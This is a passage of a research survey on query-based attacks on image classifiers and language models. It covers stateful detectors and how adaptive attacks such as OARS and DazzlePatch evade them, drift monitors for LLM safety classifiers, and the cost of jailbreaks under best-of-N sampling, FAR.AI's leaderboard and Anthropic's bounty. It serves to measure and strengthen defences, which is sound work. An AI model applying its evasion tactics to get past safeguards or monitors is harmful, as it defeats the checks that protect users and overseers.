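Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first stateful detector for these attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The detector converts each incoming picture into a short list of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists. It then measures the distance from the new list to its nearest neighbours among the lists stored from earlier queries. If the distance is below a threshold, the detector treats the query as part of an attack, and the service can block the account.

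It is hard to set the threshold for how similar queries must be before a detector flags them. If the detector wrongly flags one ordinary query in a thousand, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day will have a thousand false alarms a day. Requiring closer similarity reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

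Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested their detector against an attacker who randomly transformed each picture to hide its resemblance to the others, and the detector still worked. They did not claim that it stops transfer attacks, which leave no pattern for it to detect, and proposed combining it with a separate defence against those.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this first detector for making slow comparisons, for having been tried only on small pictures, and for clearing its memory after every detection, which let a persistent attacker with several accounts carry on. Blacklight replaces the neural network with hashes, short codes that change completely if the data change at all. It first rounds the colour values coarsely, so that tiny alterations usually disappear, and then hashes many small sections of the picture. If enough of the codes match those of one earlier picture, Blacklight rejects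 the query. Looking up a code is fast enough to compare each query with earlier ones from every account, so spreading an attack over several accounts no longer hides it.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A rejection also gives the attacker information. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) introduced an adaptive attack called OARS. OARS first uses the detector's rejections to learn how different two queries must be to avoid a match, then runs an existing attack with its queries at least that far apart. It defeated several detectors that had looked secure, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector.

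Later tests of OARS against Blacklight gave very different results. Lee and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per picture. On ImageNet, OARS succeeded for 35 per cent of pictures with HopSkipJump and 55 per cent with the 2018 attack, but on CIFAR-10 it never succeeded with either. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, found that OARS raised HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 50 per cent with only 5,000 queries. The two teams used different models and rules for success, and Lee and colleagues attacked only 20 pictures from each collection. Both results show that Blacklight can fail, but they don't settle how often.

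The inventors of three newer detectors reported that OARS never succeeded against them. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested all three against an attacker with access to scores.

GWAD, the first of these defences, examines only how each query differs from the one before. An unmodified Square Attack succeeded on 99.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures when each colour value could change by 5 per cent of its range, and GWAD detected fewer than 1 per cent of the queries. Many of the altered pictures exceeded the different limit used in the GWAD paper. When the permitted change was much smaller, the attack still succeeded on 63.8 per cent, and nearly all of those met the paper's limit too.

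The other two detectors, QPA and AdvQDet, were harder to evade. QPA links similar queries into a graph and looks for suspicious clusters, while AdvQDet compares pictures using a version of CLIP trained to recognise altered copies. Ali and colleagues designed an attack for them called DazzlePatch. In each query, it replaces the border of the target picture with one from a different photograph, so that the queries no longer look alike. It restores the original border at the end. The attack made 700 queries per run, and the testers repeated it with new random numbers to imitate an attacker who waits until the detector clears its memory. The table gives results for 200 ImageNet pictures.

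| Detector | Attack | Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Runs | Pictures that fooled the classifier (%) | Queries detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Modified Square Attack | 13 | 1 | 59.5 | 17 |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 13 | 1 | 34.5 | 3 |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 23 | 15 | 87.5 | 3 |
| AdvQDet | Modified Square Attack | 13 | 1 | 14.0 | 99.7 |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 13 | 1 | 21.0 | 41 |
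| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 13 | 10 | 39.0 | 55 |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 23 | 22 | 75.5 | 53 |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 13 | 10 | 21.5 | 69 |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 23 | 22 | 49.0 | 68 |

Random cropping cuts off part of the borrowed border and enlarges what remains, which makes the queries look alike again. The largest drop in the attack's success was from 75.5 to 49.0 per cent. A larger attack with 5,000 queries recovered some of the loss, raising success in a single run from 11 to 17 per cent.

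These results refute the claim that the detectors are unbeatable, but they are weaker evidence about a service that closes accounts. In its first run against AdvQDet, DazzlePatch triggered about 280 detections per picture. AdvQDet responds to a detection by repeating the label it gave to the earlier picture, which denies the attacker information but doesn't end the attack. If a service closed an account at each detection, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts for a one-in-five chance of success with one picture. Closing accounts would add less protection with QPA, because DazzlePatch triggered only about 18 detections per run against it.

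Lee and colleagues designed a different detector, mainly to reduce false alarms. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a detector that checks only similarity will flag them as an attack. Blacklight flagged 96 out of 100 sequences of camera stills with its ImageNet settings, and all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings. In an attack, though, each query depends on earlier answers, so the model's scores (also called soft labels) tend to drift as the attacker makes progress. Lee and colleagues collect similar queries with a loose test that uses secret random numbers, then apply a standard statistical test for whether each score is related to the ones before it. They count a sequence as an attack only if its queries are similar and its scores are related.

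On ImageNet, this method caught almost all attack queries and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of harmless ones. Blacklight caught 91 per cent of attack queries and wrongly flagged 42 per cent of harmless ones. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to remove its false alarms, it caught only 54 per cent of attack queries. Their method flagged none of the 200 camera sequences.

Its resistance to adaptive attackers is less certain. OARS failed against it, but OARS attacks only the similarity test. An attacker who knows about the second test might try to hide the drift. Some harmless sequences may also drift, such as pictures from a camera as night falls.

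### Altering the scores

A defender can also leave the queries alone and make the scores misleading. This costs almost no computation and never changes the label. Until recently the leading method was Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022. Its simplest version divides the margin L into intervals of length τ and reverses each one:

shown margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If τ is 6, the service shows a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 2 as 4. An attacker who has made progress from 5 to 2 sees the number rise and discards the improvement.

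An attacker who suspects this can look for rising numbers instead. A second version of AAA replaced the straight lines with a wave, so that the shown margin sometimes moves with the true one and sometimes against it. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found that this version also fails against an attacker that searches in one direction until it gets stuck, then in the other.

Their own defence cuts each interval into narrow strips and uses a different rule in alternate strips. With their settings, the service shows a true margin of 5 as either 5.3 or 0.3, depending on the strip. An attacker who gets 0.3 is stuck, because any picture with a true margin between 0 and 5 will show a higher margin than that. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that one classifier still labelled correctly after up to 2,500 Square Attack queries per picture.

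| Defence | Standard attack (%) | Attack that reverses when stuck (%) | Attack that sometimes accepts worse results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| Random noise added to the input | 53.8 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| AAA, straight lines | 79.9 | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| AAA, wave | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.3 |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result, at 66.3 per cent. Fu and colleagues describe this as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender, but that holds only among the few tactics they tried, all variations on one attack. The tactic that did best against their defence was a general-purpose search method rather than one designed to exploit the strips. AAA also looked strong until someone outside its design team attacked it.

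They also prove that a standard attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance that the service uses the higher of the two values and ε limits how far one step can move the scores. If p is one half and τ is ten times ε, the bound is about 0.2 per cent. In the experiments, standard attacks succeeded for between 9 and 28 per cent of pictures, depending on the classifier, so real attacks evidently take larger steps than that.

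Score-altering defences do nothing against label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. At best they protect a service as well as withholding the scores would, so they make sense only for services whose customers need scores.

### When both sides adapt

In all these experiments, one side settled its strategy before the other responded. In Adversarial Markov Games, a framework by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the attacker and defender take turns, and each learns by trial and error from the other's visible behaviour. The attacker sees only labels. It adjusts the settings of an existing attack and the transformations that disguise its queries. The defender adjusts a single distance threshold and treats a new query as hostile if it falls within that distance of the last known attack query. When it judges a query hostile, it returns the second most likely label instead of rejecting the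 query, so the attacker gets no clear sign that it has been caught.

The experiments used HopSkipJump and a random-search attack called BAGS, with 5,000 queries for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label, which is harder than obtaining any wrong label.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS success (%) | HopSkipJump success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5 | 100 |
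| Learning | None | 100 | 100 |
| Standard | Fixed distance | 0 | 7 |
| Learning | Fixed distance | 93 | 85 |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0 | 15 |
| Learning | Blacklight | 98 | 78 |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30 | 2 |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0 | 0 |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the attacker | 5 | 23 |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the defender | 0 | 1 |

The side that adapts last has a large advantage. With its standard settings, BAGS was almost useless even against an undefended model, but it always succeeded once the attacker had tuned it. A tester who tried only the standard settings would have concluded that the undefended model was nearly secure against BAGS. The defender's advantage depends just as much on continuing to learn. Against a defence that had stopped learning, BAGS's success rate recovered to 30 per cent, and on a collection of handwritten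 digits both attacks succeeded more than a third of the time.

The simulation made the defender's task easier in some respects. It ran one attack at a time, about half of all queries came from that attack, and the defender could practise against the attacks it would face. On a busy service, an attack may account for one query in a million. *CoER* (2026) applies the same kind of game to prompt injection, with an attacker who can adjust each planted instruction after seeing how the agent responded to the previous one. But both sides' histories reset after each task, so the defender cannot build up the long record that stateful detection relies on.

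### Counting flagged queries separately

A service doesn't need a stateful detector to penalise attackers. If its classifier exists to block something, such as pornography or malware, every query that the classifier blocks already counts against the sender. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and propose measuring an attack's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

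where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of being caught. They found that at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks were flagged. The reason is that these attacks search back and forth across the boundary, and one side of it is forbidden.

They compare the attacker's problem to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Halving the range each time takes the fewest drops but breaks an egg on about half of them. Climbing one floor at a time breaks only one egg but takes many more drops. An attacker can likewise approach the boundary in small steps from the permitted side, so that only the last query is flagged.

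For RayS, it was worthwhile to make more queries in total so that fewer were flagged. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the modified attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, 172 of them flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. However, the changes to the images were visible, and this detector was harder to fool than the research models. For HopSkipJump, the modified attack cut flagged queries by less than half but needed at least hundreds of times as many queries in total.

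Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that harmless queries also use up an attacker's resources. In their example, a careful attack makes 100 flagged queries and a million harmless ones on a social network that suspends accounts after ten violations and allows each account 2,400 posts a day. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, and the harmless ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit. Their attack accounts for the resources both kinds of query use and reduces the total by up to 40 per cent in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

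Debenedetti and colleagues measure attacks by the number of flagged queries and don't account for stateful detection. The two protections should reinforce each other, because an attacker who takes tiny steps to avoid being flagged sends far more near-identical pictures, which stateful detectors are designed to detect. An experiment that combined the two would be a better guide to real services than a test of either alone.

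### Recalibrating safety classifiers in use

The safety classifiers that screen language model traffic have a related problem. Their developers set the thresholds on one sample of traffic, but users and attackers later change what they write. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that watches for such changes without knowing which requests are harmful. It compares the classifier's latest scores, usually 100 of them, with a reference set by computing

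D = max | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s and the maximum runs over all values of s. A large D means that the pattern of scores has changed.

The monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8 per cent of trials, after an average of about 40 requests. The test was easy because most trials switched from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones, whereas a real attacker's few requests would be mixed in with everyone else's. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the threshold using similar traffic.

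Leong found it harder to respond to the alarm than to raise it. The method adjusts how readily the classifier abstains by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. To find those examples, it trains a small model to tell old requests from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, that model separated the two groups perfectly, so no old example counted as similar. Every weight fell to the same minimum, and the adjustment had no effect, but nothing in the output showed that it had failed. Compressing the data to 32 numbers per request helped two of the classifiers, though Leong checked this for only one kind of change.

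Leong also added a second classifier and raised an alarm when the two disagreed. This caught 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first classifier alone. But when an attacker with full access to both classifiers targeted them together, both rated 11 of 20 harmful prompts as safe.

### What these defences cost ordinary users

False alarms mainly affect users whose normal queries look alike. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs, which look very similar across classes. With the looser threshold, it wrongly flagged every picture of a 20 km/h sign as part of an attack, and with the stricter threshold it still flagged a third of them. Because AdvQDet answers a suspicious query with an earlier picture's label, it could tell an honest user that a 20 km/h sign reads 80. Misdirection like that used by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues carries the same risk. In their tests, it lowered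 accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by only about 0.3 percentage points, but those tests did not include ordinary users who send long runs of similar pictures.

Storage is affordable but limits how long a detector can keep records. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to keep 100 queries for each of a million users, or roughly a kilobyte per query. Lee and colleagues' system used about 25 megabytes in their tests, partly because it discards old sequences. QPA clears its records every 24 hours. After each deletion, a patient attacker can resume with no earlier queries on record, so services that keep records longer are better protected.

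A detector that works across accounts conflicts with users' privacy because it has to keep something derived from every customer's pictures, including medical scans or family photographs, and compare it with what it keeps from other people's. Hashes reveal less than the pictures, but they can still show that two accounts sent the same image.

Altered scores affect customers who use them as a measure of confidence. For example, a hospital might send every scan with a narrow margin to a doctor. Dashed Line Defense can shift the margin by up to τ, so the hospital could send the wrong scans. A larger τ gives better protection but allows larger shifts. Adding random noise to the input, by contrast, changes some of the labels. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, it made the classifiers mislabel between 1 and 5 per cent of pictures they had previously labelled correctly.

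## Measuring what an attack costs

Attackers who fail once can usually try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

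This arithmetic gives the wrong answer when some targets are weaker than others. Suppose an attack still succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts on average, but a tenth of the targets fail 10 per cent of the time and the rest never fail. The share of targets broken then levels off near 10 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

| Attempts per target | Success if every target has a 1% chance (%) | Success if a tenth have a 10% chance and the rest none (%) |
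|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

A test with one attempt per target gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test prompt injections on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. Some cases must have been much harder than others, because 25 independent attempts with a 57 per cent chance each would make at least one success practically certain. CAISI did find large differences between the five tasks.

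Changing a model's settings can alter this spread without altering the average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied temperature and other settings that control how randomly Meta's Llama 2 picks each word. A single reply was harmful about 20 per cent of the time at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Many requests that had almost no chance of success at low temperatures had a small chance at higher ones, which adds up over 49 attempts.

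Researchers have sometimes compared attacks without allowing for the number of attempts each one makes. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which samples replies under many settings, succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure is based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. They also sent plain harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on that model, although with a different judge. An elaborate attack that needs dozens of attempts may therefore work little better than repeating a plain request.

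### Predicting success from fewer attempts

Running thousands of attempts for every request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller test. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

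success rate ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success. If α is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that still resist.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, had an average error of 12 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

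The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a request did worse on the first attempt than one that adds a passage written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts, the random changes were more successful, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the added passages.

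Such predictions could overstate the attacker's success for two reasons. First, the beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase, even if some requests would never succeed. Second, the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 harmless replies. After 1,000 attempts with random letter changes against a small Llama model, the measured success rate was 98 per cent with one judge and 88 per cent with the other.

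### Counting calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose that testers give every black-box attack the same budget of B calls to the target model. Let sᵢ(B) be 1 if the attack succeeds on request i within B calls and 0 otherwise. For n requests, the success rate is

ASR@B = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(B).

They also report the average number of target calls,

ATC_B = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(B),

where cᵢ(B) is the number of the first successful call, or B if every call fails. Suppose an attack has a budget of ten calls for each of three requests. It succeeds on the second call for one request, on the fifth for another and never for the third. Its ASR@10 is 67 per cent, and its average is (2 + 5 + 10) / 3, or about 5.7 calls. Because a failure counts as B calls, averages are comparable only between attacks with the same budget. Refusals and blocked replies count as calls, and so does every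 reply in a batch.

In August 2026 they used this protocol to compare eleven published attacks on five models, with budgets of up to 100 calls. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the ranking of two of the attacks depended on the budget. TAP uses a language model to write many versions of a request and develop the most promising ones, while Best-of-N (BoN) makes random changes to the letters. With 5 calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests and BoN on 43.5 per cent. With 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 91.5 per cent and BoN on 96.0 per cent. TAP still used fewer calls on average, 16.2 against BoN's 27.4, because it succeeded early on the requests it could break.

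The test used 200 requests, so TAP's early lead is too large to be chance, but BoN's final lead is only nine requests. The reversal is more convincing because it also appears in the averages for all five models on a different set of 100 requests, where TAP led by 36.4 to 27.2 per cent with 5 calls and trailed by 71.6 to 78.6 per cent with 100 calls. The reversal did not happen on every model. On the 200 requests, TAP finished well ahead against GPT-4o, by 85.0 to 54.5 per cent.

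Simple attacks did well under equal budgets. A set of eight fixed templates that present the request as a programming task succeeded on an average of 90.7 per cent of the 200 requests across the five models. Of the seven attacks that use a language model, only ReNeLLM did better, and it needed an average of 3.9 calls to the target model.

An attack that makes few calls to the target may still make many to the attacker's own language model, so He and colleagues count those separately. To reach a 60 per cent success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of only one target call per request but made about 17 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR, which rewrites a request after seeing each reply, needed a budget of 13 target calls but made only about 7 calls to the attacker's model. No attack needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate.

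### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure cost by the amount of arithmetic an attack requires, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They took the idea from cryptography, where analysts rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. Running a language model once takes roughly

2 × parameters × tokens

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 300 tokens needs about 4.2 trillion. They add up every such run by the target, the attacker's model and the judge, plus the cost of any gradients.

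Their main measure is the computation needed to reach 50 per cent risk:

C₅₀ = min { C(q) : R(q) ≥ 0.5 }.

R(q) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within q queries, and C(q) is the average computation per request up to that point. Results published in June 2026 cover ten models and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight fixed templates. The table shows how the target model's size affected the results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

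| Attack | C₅₀, 0.5 billion parameters (trillion operations) | C₅₀, 3 billion | C₅₀, 7 billion | Success within ten queries, 0.5 billion (%) | Success within ten queries, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99 | 73 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99 | 97 |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99 | 94 |

GCG's cost rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while JailBroken's rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much more against expensive attacks than against cheap ones.

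Most of the twentyfold increase in compute for GCG comes from running a bigger model, not from needing more steps. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute. The fall in GCG's success from 99 to 73 per cent is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

The smaller figures also need caution, because the published totals do not match the stated method. A judge with 8 billion parameters reads about 2,000 tokens after each attempt, which takes about 32 trillion operations according to the formula. That is more than the total compute reported for JailBroken on any of the three models.

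The limit of ten queries matters most for GCG, which normally runs for hundreds of steps. If an attack has not succeeded on 50 per cent of requests within ten queries, Ehghaghi and colleagues record its cost as infinite. GCG had succeeded on 36 per cent of requests for Qwen3-4B by that point, so "infinite" means only that the attack needed more than ten steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's defences, and acknowledge that such attacks would probably lower the measured robustness.

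### Calls or computation

The two teams disagree about which resource an attacker is short of. He and colleagues prefer to measure calls to the model because every black-box attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and providers can limit them or close accounts. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much computation a closed model uses, because its size is secret. They add that a single total does not separate work done on the attacker's own machine from calls that expose the attacker to detection.

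Ehghaghi and colleagues object to the usual practice of counting queries because one query can take far more computation than another. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to reach 50 per cent success. A defender can also convert computation into electricity, machine time or money to help judge whether an attack would be worth the expense. Their own query counts can mislead, because they count each step of GCG as one query although it runs 128 candidate prompts through the model.

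Calls are the better measure of an attack on a model behind a commercial service, and computation is the better measure for a model that attackers can download and run themselves. Transfer attacks need both. In one experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to optimise prompts on a model with half a billion parameters, then tried them on one with 8 billion. The prompts succeeded on 15 per cent of requests, and more computation on the small model brought little further gain. Combining calls and computation into one total would hide how few calls to the target this attack needs.

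Neither unit includes the time a skilled person spends writing a template or designing an attack. Both units also matter little to testers who, like Nasr and colleagues, ask only whether a defence can fail.

### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

Some of these costs can be combined into a dollar figure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the California nonprofit research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

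The test set contained 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 goals per field. Combinations that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 new goals, and those that worked on at least half of the new goals were tried on the full 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the goals in at least one field.

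| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound of about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound of about $14,000 |

Repetition alone does not explain the difference. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 goals ten times without a jailbreak, Grok complied at least once for 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude for none.

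FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. A jailbreak needed to work in only one field to count, and the tests found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

#### How the estimate works

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for each field:

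cost ≈ c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × T × r.

Here c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of combinations that pass a quick check on 8 goals. T is the number of combinations the attacker expects to try before finding one that works. The factor r raises the cost if the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. It takes 103 attempts to confirm, with conventional statistical confidence, that a jailbreak exceeds the 75 per cent threshold. If a tenth of combinations pass the quick check, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103.

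By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where random search found none. An attacker who skips the quick check would pay about $700 to $950 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, but the ranking of the fields changed. Cyber was the cheapest field in which to attack Grok by the simple average, at $24, and the most expensive by the second method, at $206. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. They also leave out the labour of building FAR.AI's software, which the attacker is assumed to have already.

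#### What zero successes can rule out

Finding nothing in 1,000 random trials shows that working combinations are rare, but some may still exist. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. More generally, the statistical rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, after n trials without a success. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, more than 300,000 could therefore work.

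The lower bound of about $14,000 is based on a success rate of 0.3 per cent, at which a random searcher would have to try about 333 combinations on average. If fewer combinations worked, the average search would take longer. Timm and colleagues state with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least about $14,000, but the bound applies only to the average cost. Even at 0.3 per cent, about a quarter of random searchers would succeed within their first 100 combinations.

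The bound is also the same, $14,200, for every model and field in which random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT is more secure. The 500 expert combinations are not a random sample, so they cannot tighten the statistical bound. They are still informative, because the expert's success rate against Grok was 77 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for random search.

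#### Errors by the judge

All these results depend on an automated judge. If an attack's true success rate is a, the measured rate is on average

t · a + f · (1 − a),

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can distort comparisons between models even if it is equally accurate on both. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models.

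Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 replies that members of their own team had labelled. After they reviewed the disagreements, the judge's false-positive rate was 2.3 per cent and its false-negative rate was 23.6 per cent. The review may have made the judge look slightly better than it is, because they did not recheck replies on which the judge and the first labeller agreed. The labellers were not specialists in weapons or cyber attacks, and nobody checked whether the instructions in the replies would work.

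At these error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of the goals for the judge to record a 75 per cent success rate. The mistakes may cluster on particular topics, so the true figure will vary, but the test was clearly stricter than its stated threshold. It probably missed some universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. The judge's false-negative rate on the other two companies' models is unknown, because the labelled sample contained 100 replies each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real success.

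#### Attacks the leaderboard left out

The leaderboard's most important limitation is that it excludes attacks that adapt to the target. Every combination was static. Some sent a follow-up message, but its wording did not depend on the model's reply. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that revise a prompt based on the target's responses because running them for every combination and goal would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

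The lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore does not apply to adaptive attacks, which could cost less. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time in a simulated office. Testers from the US and UK governments then designed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it.

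## Human red-teaming competitions and bounties

FAR.AI's leaderboard left out attackers who revise their approach after each reply, which skilled people do well. Companies and governments recruit such people for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Some organisers hold competitions with a deadline and a leaderboard, while others offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report.

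Red-teaming competitions and bounties measure what a particular group achieved in a fixed time, for a given prize, with whatever feedback the organisers gave them. A successful attack proves that someone can break the system under those conditions, but a failure is harder to interpret because the participants may have lacked the time, skill or incentive to keep trying.

### Anthropic's private bounty

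Anthropic has published detailed tests of this kind on a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the developers train two filters on them. One filter checks the request, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

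The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions in a row. If an attacker had an independent 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because a real attacker could find some of the missing steps elsewhere.

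Anthropic invited 405 people to a two-month bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on, and paid out $95,000 in total. It told participants how the defence was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more.

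None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The choice of questions mattered a lot, since over 30 reports answered the easiest and only four answered the hardest.

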